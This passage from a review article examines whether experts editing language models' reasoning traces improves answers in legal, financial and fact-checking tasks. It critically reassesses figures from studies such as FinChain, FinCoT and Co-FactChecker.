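| Faulty chain of evidence | Check each piece of evidence and the links between them | 1.36 |
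| Wrong compensation | Split up the claim and recalculate it with code | 0.55 |
| Wrong division of liability | Look up the rules and examine each party's role | 0.43 |
| Unenforceable judgment | Check how a court could enforce it | 0.42 |

These losses add up to 10.78 points, nearly twice what the system lost when Shi and colleagues removed all correction, so they cannot be read as separate contributions. They still suggest that looking up the law was the most useful remedy.

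In one published case, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator, saying that the floor was wet. As in the loan agreement, the system had the facts right but started with the wrong rule. It applied strict liability, under which the operator could be liable even if it had been careful. It then retrieved the ordinance and several precedents, which require only reasonable care. The system changed its analysis and rejected the claim because the operator had hired a cleaning contractor, put up warning signs and inspected the floor regularly.

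### How much of the gain came from correction

The full system matched the decisions of Hong Kong courts in 80.27% of cases. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the same model to predict judgments without any checking of steps, and it reached 72.37%. The two systems differed in other ways too, so correction alone may not explain the gap.

With checking and correction switched off, the system scored 74.49%. Identifying disputes and reasoning in steps therefore added 2.12 of the 7.90 extra points, and correction added the other 5.78. If those 5.78 points represent the answers that correction fixed minus those it made wrong, it fixed at least 23% of the wrong answers. The actual rate could be higher, because Shi and colleagues do not report how many right answers became wrong.

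Shi and colleagues also tested whether choosing among several attempts would work as well as correction, a tougher control than a plain retry. They had the model produce ten complete answers for each case and used their trained checker to choose the best. This reached 76.82%, 3.45 points below correction. On a set of Chinese criminal cases, correction led by 2.40 points.

Unlike the ten attempts, correction could look up statutes and earlier cases. No version of the system received the same legal material at the start and then worked without correction. Engel and colleagues improved their predictions just by supplying relevant doctrine, so part of correction's remaining lead may come from access to this material. The specialised checker mattered less, since the system still scored 78.12% when Shi and colleagues replaced it with a model they had only prompted to check the steps.

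Some facts in the case descriptions are also a problem because they came from the court's own reasoning. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add them so that each description would contain enough information to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for descriptions that gave away the result.

Some of the court's reasoning still appeared in the case descriptions given to the system. In one example, a failing shirt factory sold its export quota for $5,500, though experts had valued the quota at $50,000 to $55,000, and a liquidator tried to undo the sale. The description includes the point that prices fluctuated too much for hindsight to be a guide, which also appears in the court's reasons for letting the sale stand. Every version of the system had this help, so it doesn't explain the gain from correction, but 80% is probably too optimistic for a dispute that no court has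 decided.

### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

Agreement with a court or an answer key doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) assessed both the reasoning and the conclusions, using 175 questions from a textbook on American civil procedure. It sorted faulty steps into three types: misinterpretations of the law or the situation, irrelevant points and invented facts. Its categories for conclusions include one for correct conclusions that rest on false premises.

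One example concerns a student called Marla, who moves to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterward. American law treats her as domiciled in Colorado if she lives there and intends to remain indefinitely, which only requires having no definite plan to leave. One model misread the test and wrote that her intentions were ambiguous, but still chose Colorado. If a lawyer corrected that step, the reasoning would improve but the answer would stay the same.

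GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, but only 44.5% with error-free reasoning. This would mean that two in five of its right answers rested partly on a mistake. That estimate is probably too high, because GPT-4o also marked the reasoning and, in tests against human markers, wrongly flagged between 6% and 14% of sound steps. At a rate of 10%, a chain of five sound steps would have about a 41% chance of at least one false flag, if the marking errors were independent.

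People marked answers from GPT-4-turbo, an earlier model, on a smaller sample of 30 questions. It got 18 right, but 3 of those (17%) had faulty reasoning. When GPT-4o marked the full set, it marked about 42% of GPT-4-turbo's right answers as containing an error. Right answers with faulty reasoning certainly occur, but the human figure is a better guide to how often, even though the sample is small.

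Mishra and colleagues also gave models their definitions of the common errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and it fell in two of the eight comparisons. A general warning against misreading the law leaves the model to find the misreading, which an expert would normally do.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured which combinations of phrases in a case influenced the models' judgments, rather than examining their written reasoning. Even when the output looked correct, a significant portion of these combinations represented misleading or irrelevant logic. An expert reading the trace can correct such influences only if the model writes them down.

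*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of better reasoning without better answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict the outcome. One version of the prompt included a four-step test written by a legal expert: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

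Three law students compared the assessments with the Court's own and rated how thorough each step was. The expert's test raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But correct predictions fell from 18 to 17 of 22, the number GPT-5.4 would have got by predicting a violation every time. Ratings were also almost the same for right predictions (4.27) and wrong ones (4.20), so a lawyer could not have used the quality of an assessment to tell which predictions to trust.

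One case concerned a Turkish prisoner whose wife had sent printouts about physiotherapy and property management, which the prison withheld. GPT-5.4 had the expert's sound test in its prompt, but its argument was vague and incomplete. It wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. Under the test, it should then have stopped and predicted a violation, but it went on to the next step. It also missed the practical point that persuaded the Court, which was that staff could not reasonably check large bundles of printouts for hidden messages.

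The last step of the published prompt reverses the outcomes, telling the model to predict a violation if the interference was justified and no violation if it wasn't. GPT-5.4 probably ignored this instruction, since the Court usually found a violation in these cases and following it would have produced many more wrong predictions. Unless the mistake is only in the published version, this is a rare example of a model overriding an expert's error, and it makes the comparison of prediction accuracy less reliable. The ratings of the first three steps are less affected.

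Raina and colleagues also found that three leading models, acting as judges, agreed with each other much more than with the law students. This casts some doubt on the quality scores in other studies that used models as judges. However, legal experts agreed with 88% of DeepSeek-R1's grades in a sample that Yu and colleagues checked.

A better justification can still be useful when the conclusion was already right, because courts have to give reasons and the losing side may appeal against bad ones. A lawyer could reasonably spend an hour improving the argument, but the same editing risks making a wrong conclusion more persuasive. The students also rated a finished assessment, not the hidden trace, so nobody could check whether the reasons it gave were the ones that produced the prediction.

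### Practising lawyers

None of these studies measured whether a model's answers improved after practising lawyers edited its reasoning trace. The Brazilian professors wrote their explanations for exam candidates. In the Hong Kong study, legal experts helped define the errors and remedies, law undergraduates annotated the cases, and software made every correction. For *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026), legal experts reviewed passages that software had selected to explain predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases. They disagreed with the explanations, but were asked only to evaluate them, not to correct a trace and rerun the model.

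## Financial tests: expert procedures and errors in chained calculations

Financial answers are often easier to mark than legal ones because many are a single number. It is also clearer which edits to a calculation should matter. Each figure is used to compute the next, so correcting an input or a formula should change the result, as correcting the earnings figure did for the loan covenant. An investment recommendation has no such chain of calculations, so the model may still recommend buying after an analyst rewrites the paragraph about a company's competitors.

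A model's rating may come from its source material rather than its reasoning. *Fin-Bias* (2026) describes a case in which a Llama 3 model read an analyst's report and followed the analyst's rating in its own reasoning. When the researchers deleted that rating from the report, the model gave a different one. This is a single case, and the researchers edited the report, not the model's reasoning trace. But an expert who edited only the trace would have left the analyst's rating in the report, where the model could still read it.

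### Expert procedures in the prompt

Most of the financial research concerns questions with a definite answer. In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) tried to improve such answers by giving models an expert's procedure to follow. An AI research agent gathered problem-solving strategies from exam notes, textbooks and industry guides. Reviewers with financial training checked the material, and the team turned it into flowcharts for nine topics, which took about two hours of expert effort per topic. Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) holders reviewed the flowcharts for soundness but did not guarantee their precision.

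The flowcharts went into the prompt as Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. The bond flowchart starts with the investor's purpose, then covers interest rates, the bond's features, and its risk and yield, and ends with a recommendation and a later review. It includes an instruction to consider duration, which measures how much a bond's price moves when interest rates change, but no formula for calculating it.

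The test used 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the CFA exams. Each model answered them with four prompts: the question alone, a plain instruction to reason step by step, a template with separate tagged sections for reasoning and answer, and the same kind of template with all nine flowcharts added. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each prompt and, for the last two, the average output length in tokens.

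| Model | Question alone | Step by step | Tags | Flowcharts | Length, tags | Length, flowcharts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 390 | 2,220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 220 | 290 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 3,420 | 380 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 250 | 360 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 1,350 | 1,230 |
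| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 310 | 320 |
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 65.7 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 2,220 | 1,920 |
| DianJin-R1 (finance) | 78.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 79.8 | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| Fin-o1 (finance) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 580 | 790 |

Of the 17.3-point gain that Nitarach and colleagues emphasise for Qwen3-8B-Base, 15.3 points came from the tags alone and only 2 from adding the flowcharts. The flowcharts were the best of the four prompts for three models, but for the other six, the plain instruction to reason step by step, which needs no expert, did better.

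The effect on length is similarly uneven. Adding the flowcharts to the tags cut Qwen3-8B-Base's output to a ninth of its length with tags alone, but the step-by-step instruction produced even shorter answers, at 310 tokens. On five of the nine models, adding the flowcharts made the output longer.

Two models, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and Fin-o1, scored lower with the flowcharts than with the question alone. Fin-o1's developers had already trained it to reason about finance. Nitarach and colleagues suspect that the prescribed steps interfered with the models' own way of working. Legal experts gave the same explanation when a fixed sequence of steps worsened reasoning models' analysis of insider-trading cases.

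To compare topics, the team also gave the models one flowchart at a time for all 1,032 questions. Qwen3-8B-Base scored between 78.9% and 80.7% with each flowchart. The economics flowchart helped about as much as the others, although most of the questions had nothing to do with economics. For this model, having a procedure apparently mattered more than whether it matched the question's topic.

DianJin-R1 was far more sensitive to which flowcharts it was given. It scored 79.8% with all nine, 71.8% with only the derivatives flowchart, and 55.5% with only the economics flowchart. With the economics flowchart, its answers averaged 12,650 tokens, and some may have run into the length limit of about 16,000.

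Nitarach and colleagues guided the models' reasoning in advance. Nobody corrected faulty steps in the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such corrections repair an answer.

### How an error spreads, and how to catch it

Suppose someone invests $5,000 for three years at 6% a year, with interest added quarterly, and asks how much interest they will earn. There are two steps:

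1. Future value = 5,000 × (1 + 0.06/4)¹² = 5,978.09
2. Interest = 5,978.09 − 5,000 = 978.09

If a model forgets to divide the rate by four, step 1 gives 10,060.98 and the interest comes to 5,060.98, more than five times the correct amount. Step 2 adds no further error. An expert who corrects the rate and has the model redo the rest should get the right answer.

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer chain of calculations. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a four-step calculation without a mistake only 66% of the time.

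In *FINCHAIN*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) built a test that checks each step of such calculations. They wrote 290 question templates as short computer programs, covering 58 topics. Each program picks random numbers, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate figure. Running each program ten times gave 2,900 questions, each with two to four steps.

Their measure, ChainEval, compares the model's steps with the program's. A pair of steps earns credit only if the figures agree:

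step score = similarity of meaning × (1 if the figures are within 5% of each other, otherwise 0)

Software then lines up the two chains in order, allowing for models that split or merge steps, and combines the step scores into an alignment score. The final formula is

ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × final answer

where the final answer counts as 1 if it is also within 5%, and 0 if not.

The 5% allowance follows auditing practice, but it can let a real mistake through. If the model in the savings example added interest once a year instead of quarterly, it would get 955.08, which is 2.4% too low, and both of its figures would pass. A lawyer or analyst would still want that step corrected, and a 2% difference can determine whether a company has breached a covenant.

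The strongest of the 26 models in the study were GPT-4.1, which gave the right final figure 84.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (83.3%) and GPT-5 (82.0%). Fin-R1 scored 52.8%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. On a comparable set of engineering problems, the five best models in *EngTrace* (2025) together lost only 231 of 11,250 possible points on final answers.

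### Which errors need an expert

Xie and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand in a sample of 200 questions. These are the counts for three of the six models they examined:

| Type of error | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Finance-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 141 | 20 |
| Calculation | 15 | 36 | 49 |
| Wrong concept or formula | 19 | 17 | 62 |
| Wrong sign or direction | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong unit or precision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
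| Unreadable format | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| Invented fact or figure | 0 | 0 | 34 |

A wrong formula can cause a large error even when the arithmetic is right. In one question, GPT-5-mini had to rebalance a portfolio worth 60,427 so that a holding of 47,408 rose to 80% of the total. It wrote 47,408 + x = 0.8 × (60,427 + x), as if x were new money, and got 4,668. Rebalancing only moves existing money, so the total stays the same, and correcting that line to 47,408 + x = 0.8 × 60,427 would have given the right answer, 933.60.

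Correcting calculation errors doesn't require an expert, because software can redo the arithmetic. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) found these errors at similar rates on easy and hard problems, and recommends giving models calculation tools or help from another model. Code can't correct a wrong formula, however, because it computes whatever formula it is given.

Financial knowledge matters most in choosing the rule. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) examined models' wrong answers to questions about credit-card agreements. The most common error was applying the wrong formula or contract rule after identifying the right concept, even though the models had often found the relevant wording in the agreement. Calculation errors made up only 14%, and another 18% involved unnecessary steps or assumptions, similar to the add-back in the loan case. The models usually calculated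 correctly once they had the right rule and inputs, which suggests that an expert could help by supplying them.

### Right figures from faulty steps

As in the legal tests, a model can get the right answer from faulty steps. MBZUAI, the university behind much of the FinChain research, makes this point in the headline of *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026). As evidence, it cites several models that scored much higher on final answers than on ChainEval. GPT-5, for instance, scored 82.0% on final answers and 66.6 on ChainEval.

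This gap doesn't show how many chains were faulty, because ChainEval measures how closely a solution resembles the reference, and a sound solution in different words loses points. GPT-5-mini scored 67.2 on ChainEval, but people who read its solutions found nothing wrong with 80.5% of them.

A rougher but more direct estimate compares the share of correct final figures with the share of flawless solutions. For GPT-5-mini these are nearly equal, at 80.3% and 80.5%, so it seldom reached a correct figure through faulty steps. For DeepSeek V3.2 they are 84.2% and 70.5%. For Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, they are 54.0% and 23.5%, which would mean that more than half of its correct final figures followed an error in an earlier step.

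These estimates could be quite inaccurate, because the first share comes from all 2,900 questions and the second from only 200. On a separate sample of 200, GPT-5's share of correct figures was 69.5%, more than 12 points below its overall score. Some of the errors were also trivial. One published example of a "calculation error" is GPT-5-mini's 3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = 6,693,751.51, but the multiplication is correct and the result is within about 0.2% of the reference figure.

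When financial experts rated 100 answers separately for reasoning and accuracy, the two ratings correlated above 0.94. The sample deliberately mixed strong and weak models, which raises the correlation, but good reasoning and accurate answers clearly tended to go together.

Newer models in other technical subjects show the same thing on a smaller scale. An automatic check in *EngTrace* flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from its five best models. The check could not detect cases where a model misstated a rule but still calculated correctly, so a human reader has to find those.

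Many mistakes in a model's reasoning do not affect its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a mistake but reached the right answer, on questions that included advanced physics. In eight, the mistake was in an abandoned approach or the model had repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side point, and in another seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. An expert who corrected all 24 would have spent most of the time on steps the answer did not depend on.

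### Good steps, wrong answers

Editing is more promising in the reverse case, where the steps are mostly sound but the final figure is wrong. *RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) introduced a similar test in Russian and ran it on eight open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their steps scored 0.65 out of 1 for agreement with the reference solutions, but only 29.4% of their final answers were right. Final-answer accuracy ranged from 8.0% on loans to 66.0% on financial ratios.

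Arabov concludes that models can set out the reasoning but fail at the last calculation, as some do. One model correctly worked out a taxable income of 198,502 roubles, then multiplied it by 13% and got 25,705 instead of 25,805.26. But errors accumulating across steps could alone produce most of the gap between step accuracy and final-answer accuracy. If each step has a 65% chance of being right, all three steps of a typical problem will be right only 27% of the time. The marking also allowed steps to be up to 15% out, but final answers only 5%.

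The 29.4% may be too low. The tax answer is within 0.4% of the correct figure, so it should have passed, but Arabov lists it as wrong. Another answer listed as wrong, 7.78%, was calculated by subtracting inflation from an investment return. The exact method gives 7.44%, so this answer is also within the 5% allowance, even though the formula is wrong.

### Corrections by finance professionals

There seem to be few, if any, trials in which analysts, accountants or credit officers corrected a model's steps and researchers then measured the accuracy of its new answers. This is a serious gap because firms need to know whether checking a model's work is worth the time. *FinanceQA* (2025) argues that even a model with 80% accuracy has little practical value in an investment firm, since a person must still verify all its output. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) recommends making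 models show their calculations so that people can spot wrong formulas and missing variables.

Financial experts corrected model-assisted reasoning while building FinChain. A language model had helped write the 290 templates, and ten reviewers, three from industry and seven graduate students, found faults in 29 of them. Most of the faults concerned units, rounding or unclear wording. Five templates used the wrong formula and three had a mathematical or logical error. The reviewers rewrote the faulty code, and each program then recalculated everything that depended on the change, which a language model continuing from a corrected trace isn't guaranteed to do.

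*FrontierFinance* (2026) asked experts whether someone could refine the spreadsheets and other financial models built by AI agents or would have to start again. The experts would have restarted six of those built by Claude Opus 4.6, two by GPT-5.4 and one by human experts. The paper concludes that correcting AI output is often less efficient than rebuilding it, but GPT-5.4's count was only one higher than the humans'. The agents took less than an hour per task on average, compared with 18.3 hours for people, which leaves a lot of time for corrections. The graders judged whether correction was feasible but did not test how accurate the corrected versions would be.

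The closest field evidence comes from sales forecasting, where planners routinely adjust a statistical system's forecasts. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, perhaps because planners made them when they knew something specific, such as an upcoming promotion, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism. However, planners changed only the system's output, not the method that produced it, and no system reasoned again from their corrections.

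## Trials on public claims and complex decisions

Many policy questions have no single right answer. An expert can still correct a false step in the model's reasoning about them, but it is much harder to tell whether the correction improved the answer. For example, the facts settle whether a borrower has breached a loan covenant, but not how the lender should respond. The lender could waive the breach, charge a higher rate or demand its money back, and two bankers who agree on every fact might still choose differently.

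### Why these answers are hard to mark

Even factual claims about politics often lack a clear verdict. Many mix truth and falsehood or leave out important context, so fact-checking organisations use graded labels. Snopes has "mostly true", "mixture" and "mostly false", while USA Today has "partly false", "false implication" and "missing context". Sahnan and colleagues note that choosing between neighbouring labels requires knowing the wider story around a claim, which the evidence a model retrieves may not include. If an edit moves a verdict from "mostly false" to "mixture", one fact-checker might count it as a repair and another as a harm.

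Reviewers disagree even on fairly simple tasks. Consult is a UK government tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), two people separately checked its work on each of 17,000 responses about disability benefits and employment support. They chose identical themes for only 65% of the responses, even though both started from Consult's suggestions. Using one person's themes as the answer key would therefore mark the other person wrong on about a third of the responses.

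Researchers can sometimes use published findings as an answer key. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy evaluations against findings from economics and social science, and the models systematically failed on counter-intuitive cases. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) had no such key for its analyses of public opinion, so it interviewed experts and compared the model's themes with reports by human analysts. Agreement with those reports shows that the model found the same themes as the analysts, who may have missed some.

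### How Co-FactChecker turns comments into edits

Sahnan and colleagues' trial of Co-FactChecker comes closest to testing trace editing with professionals. The system collects documents about a claim, and a reasoning model uses them to write a trace, a verdict and a short explanation. A small editor model then turns each of the fact-checker's comments into a removal, a modification or general guidance, and the reasoning model continues from the edited trace.

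One example is a claim about gun bans. The model took an inauthentic source as evidence, confused a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns, and concluded that the claim was true. A removal could delete the step that relied on the bad source, and a modification could correct the confusion between the two bans. Guidance could tell the model to quote the politicians' exact words. The expert in the example asked for this in dialogue, but the model then did not give a verdict.

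The editor model has only 3 billion parameters and often makes poor choices, so it drafts several versions of each modification or piece of guidance, and a larger model picks the best. The larger model rates modifications higher when they follow the fact-checker's comment, avoid speculation and have direct support in the retrieved documents. A fact-checker is useful partly because they know things the search didn't find, but a correction based on that knowledge might score badly on the last criterion.

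### Results with a simulated fact-checker

Sahnan and colleagues ran their main test on two sets of claims. ExClaim has 987 claims from four fact-checking websites, and AmbiguousSnopes has 172 Snopes claims that are neither fully true nor fully false. GPT-4o-mini acted as the fact-checker, using a grading checklist that included whether the model's label matched the correct one.

They scored verdicts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how often a label is right when the model uses it) with recall (what share of the claims that deserve a label receive it). Trace agreement, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistent the trace is with the expert's article and how much of the article it covers.

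| Method | F1, ExClaim | F1, Ambiguous | Trace agreement, ExClaim | Trace agreement, Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Unaided model with step-by-step search | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Simulated expert picks one of several attempts | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Editing with guidance only | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
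| Editing without guidance | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Full editing | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Full editing raised F1 over the unaided model by 11 points on ExClaim (95% confidence interval 7 to 16) and by 9 points on AmbiguousSnopes (0.1 to 16). The evidence for a gain is strong on ExClaim but weaker on AmbiguousSnopes, where the interval barely excludes zero.

Luck probably explains little of the gain from editing. In the third row, the simulated expert could choose among several fresh attempts, a more generous control than a plain retry, but F1 rose by only 3 points on one set and 1 point on the other. Extra computation explains more. In the second row, the model explored alternative reasoning steps and kept the most promising ones without an expert, and this achieved a little under half of editing's gain on each set.

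Editing beat dialogue by 4 points on each set, with confidence intervals of −4 to 12 points on ExClaim and −0.1 to 14 on AmbiguousSnopes. Both intervals include zero, so the true difference could be substantial or nonexistent.

The scores are also low for a system whose simulated expert had access to the correct verdict. An F1 of 0.28 is far below the maximum of 1, though it doesn't mean that 28% of the verdicts were correct. Sahnan and colleagues don't describe a filter to keep the correct label out of the feedback, like the one Choi and colleagues used for their answers. GPT-4o-mini may have written poor comments, the editor may have misapplied them, or the reasoning model may have kept its original verdict. The paper doesn't separate these causes, and it reports no repair or harm rates.

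### Better traces, similar explanations

Editing raised the trace's agreement with the expert article by 10 points on ExClaim and 6 on AmbiguousSnopes. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it seems, because the simulated expert had access to the article when it wrote its comments, and the editor then put those comments into the trace. The trace would resemble the article more closely even if the corrections had no effect on the model's verdict.

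The explanations that readers would see barely changed. Their overlap in wording with the expert's explanations rose from 0.21 to 0.23 on ExClaim and from 0.11 to 0.13 on AmbiguousSnopes, where dialogue reached 0.18.

A separate model also graded explanations for 300 ExClaim claims on a scale of 1 to 5. With editing, the average grade for correctness rose from 4.08 to 4.25, while the average for how easy the explanation was to understand as a justification rose from 3.94 to 4.74. Dialogue also averaged 4.74 for ease of understanding. Both methods therefore made the verdict look better explained much more than they made the explanation more accurate. The correctness grades may not mean much, since an older automatic system, FactCheckGPT, got 4.09 for its explanations although its F1 for verdicts was only 0.16.

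### Whether deletion is decisive

In Sahnan and colleagues' theorem, editing has an advantage over dialogue because an edit can delete a faulty step and a message can't. Their own results give this only limited support. With guidance alone, the system added a short passage to the end of the trace and left every faulty step in place. It still reached 0.26 on ExClaim and 0.31 on AmbiguousSnopes, which accounts for 9 of the 11 points gained on the first and 8 of the 9 on the second.

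Removals and modifications without guidance did about as well, at 0.25 and 0.31. Either kind of edit seems able to achieve most of what the other does. For example, an expert who tells the model to distinguish between two kinds of gun ban may not also need to rewrite the sentence that conflated them.

Guidance alone also scored 2 to 3 points higher than dialogue, even though the faulty steps stayed in the model's context in both cases. The model may treat guidance in its own trace as its own earlier conclusion, but treat a message as something to answer. The difference may also arise because the system always removes the old verdict before the model continues, whereas dialogue leaves it in the context. Garcia's experiments showed that a stated conclusion can strongly bias a model toward returning to its first answer, so deleting the verdict may matter more than deleting the steps that led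 to it.

These differences are small compared with the wide confidence intervals around editing's lead over dialogue. The experiment shows neither that deleting faulty steps is useless nor that it is decisive. A cleaner test would remove the old verdict in every case, give the model identical comments, and vary only whether the faulty step stayed in the trace.

Instructing the model in dialogue to edit its own trace gave an F1 of only 0.22 on both sets, lower than ordinary dialogue did. A company that can't edit the trace directly is unlikely to get the same effect by asking the model to edit it.

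### Larger models

Editing's lead over dialogue in verdicts was smaller with larger models, while its lead in trace agreement was not. These are the AmbiguousSnopes results for five reasoning models:

| Model | F1, unaided | F1, dialogue | F1, editing | Trace agreement, dialogue | Trace agreement, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
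| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Olmo-32B Think | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The lead in verdicts fell steadily across the three DeepSeek models here, but on ExClaim it rose from 3 points to 4 before falling to 2. With GLM 5.2, the strongest model in the table, editing and dialogue both improved the verdicts considerably and finished 2 points apart. With this model, the expert's feedback seems to matter more for the verdict than whether it is given through editing or dialogue.

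Editing's lead in trace agreement was 18 points with the 70-billion-parameter model, twice as large as with the 32-billion one. Part of the lead comes from scoring only the last trace from each dialogue, although a dialogue spreads its reasoning over several. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Sahnan and colleagues also joined the traces from each dialogue and had a model summarise them. Editing's lead then shrank from 13 points to 4 on ExClaim and from 9 to 4 on AmbiguousSnopes. A fact-checker who wants a single record of the reasoning would still benefit from editing, but asking for a summary would also help.

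### What fact-checkers made of it

Two experts from leading fact-checking organisations and three researchers in automated fact-checking then tried both methods. For each session, the software picked one of 14 claims that professional organisations had recently checked. Participants gave three rounds of feedback with each method and said after every round which method had worked better.

They preferred editing overall and on every specific criterion: the quality of the reasoning and verdict, the usefulness of the trace, how well the model followed feedback, and effort. On quality, though, they also reported several ties and cases where both methods performed badly. Sahnan and colleagues report only preferences, although they could have compared the final verdicts with published ones, since all 14 claims had already been professionally fact-checked. With two professionals among five participants,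 the trial is also weak evidence of what fact-checkers in general would think.

When asked whether working with a model would make fact-checking faster, participants gave an average score of 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential" and 4 meant "Mostly yes". The question was about collaboration in general, so the score isn't a rating of trace editing.

Their comments explain the lukewarm score. Under both methods, when the retrieved documents were insufficient, the model often failed to notice, speculated about missing details and resisted correction. Participants had been instructed to treat the evidence as sufficient, but they evidently didn't think it was. The model also made elementary mistakes, such as confusing a person's words with a journalist's paraphrase, which the experts had to spend time fixing.

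Each method also had problems. In dialogue, users sometimes had to remind the model of the claim. In editing, the editor misread one comment, and the reasoning went wrong as a result. A wrong edit can destroy a sound step, whereas a misread message leaves the original reasoning in the conversation. Sahnan and colleagues suggest letting users inspect the proposed edits, which would reduce this risk but require more checking.

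### Decisions with no answer key

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) studied decision-making rather than claim-checking. They first interviewed five professionals from banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance, with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals complained that chat systems were slow to understand what they wanted, gave them too much text and didn't show the assumptions behind their answers. They also said the systems cited reports without identifying the table or paragraph a figure came from. One participant wanted "a clear, defendable takeaway" to show a superior.

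Chang and colleagues then built Criticality, a system that lays out its reasoning in parts, including the goal, the assumptions, a comparison of the options and the likely consequences. The user can edit each part before the system writes the next. The model writes these parts for the user to read, separately from any hidden reasoning trace.

The system also searches a report the user supplies for passages that support or contradict each assumption. It switches off assumptions that the report contradicts or doesn't sufficiently support, and the user can switch them back on. Only active content feeds into later parts. An edit therefore always changes what the model works from, whereas an expert's edit to a summary of hidden reasoning may not.

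In the paper's scenario, a student is choosing a career in technology. The report, a global survey of employers, contradicts an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, but the student restores the assumption because it fits their own situation. The student may be right, since the survey contains no information about them, or may be fooling themselves. Either way, the system will build the rest of its argument on that assumption.

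The comparison of options is a grid, in which each option has a score on each criterion and the user sets how much each criterion matters, from 1 to 10:

overall score = Σ (weight of criterion × option's score on it)

Suppose a lender uses such a grid to decide what to do about the breached covenant:

| Criterion | First weight | Revised weight | Waive the breach | Demand repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
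| Recovering the money | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Keeping the customer | 5 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

With the first weights, waiving scores 65 and demanding repayment scores 50. With the revised weights, the scores are 63 and 78, so the recommendation changes to demanding repayment. The lender has changed its priorities and neither set of weights is a mistake, so it makes no sense to ask whether the edit repaired or harmed the answer. If the lender had instead corrected a false figure for what it could recover, the edit would have been a repair in the ordinary sense, even though the scores in the grid would have changed in the same way.

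### Better rationales or better decisions

Chang and colleagues compared Criticality, which let users steer and repair the reasoning as it developed, with ChatGPT 5 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that showed its reasoning but gave users little control over it. Thirteen participants each made two decisions based on documents, one with each system, and wrote a rationale for each decision. Raters who didn't know which system a participant had used preferred the rationales written with Criticality. Participants also often preferred Criticality.

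Blind rating is a strength because it stops the raters from favouring the new system, but they rated the written justifications rather than the decisions themselves. The paper's introduction says participants "produced higher-quality decisions", and its evidence for this is the same ratings. A persuasive rationale can accompany a poor decision, as Raina and colleagues found when better-argued legal assessments did not lead to better predictions.

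The design also cannot show whether Criticality changed anyone's decision, because each participant used the two systems for different tasks. To test this, a better design would have people record a decision, edit the reasoning and then decide again.

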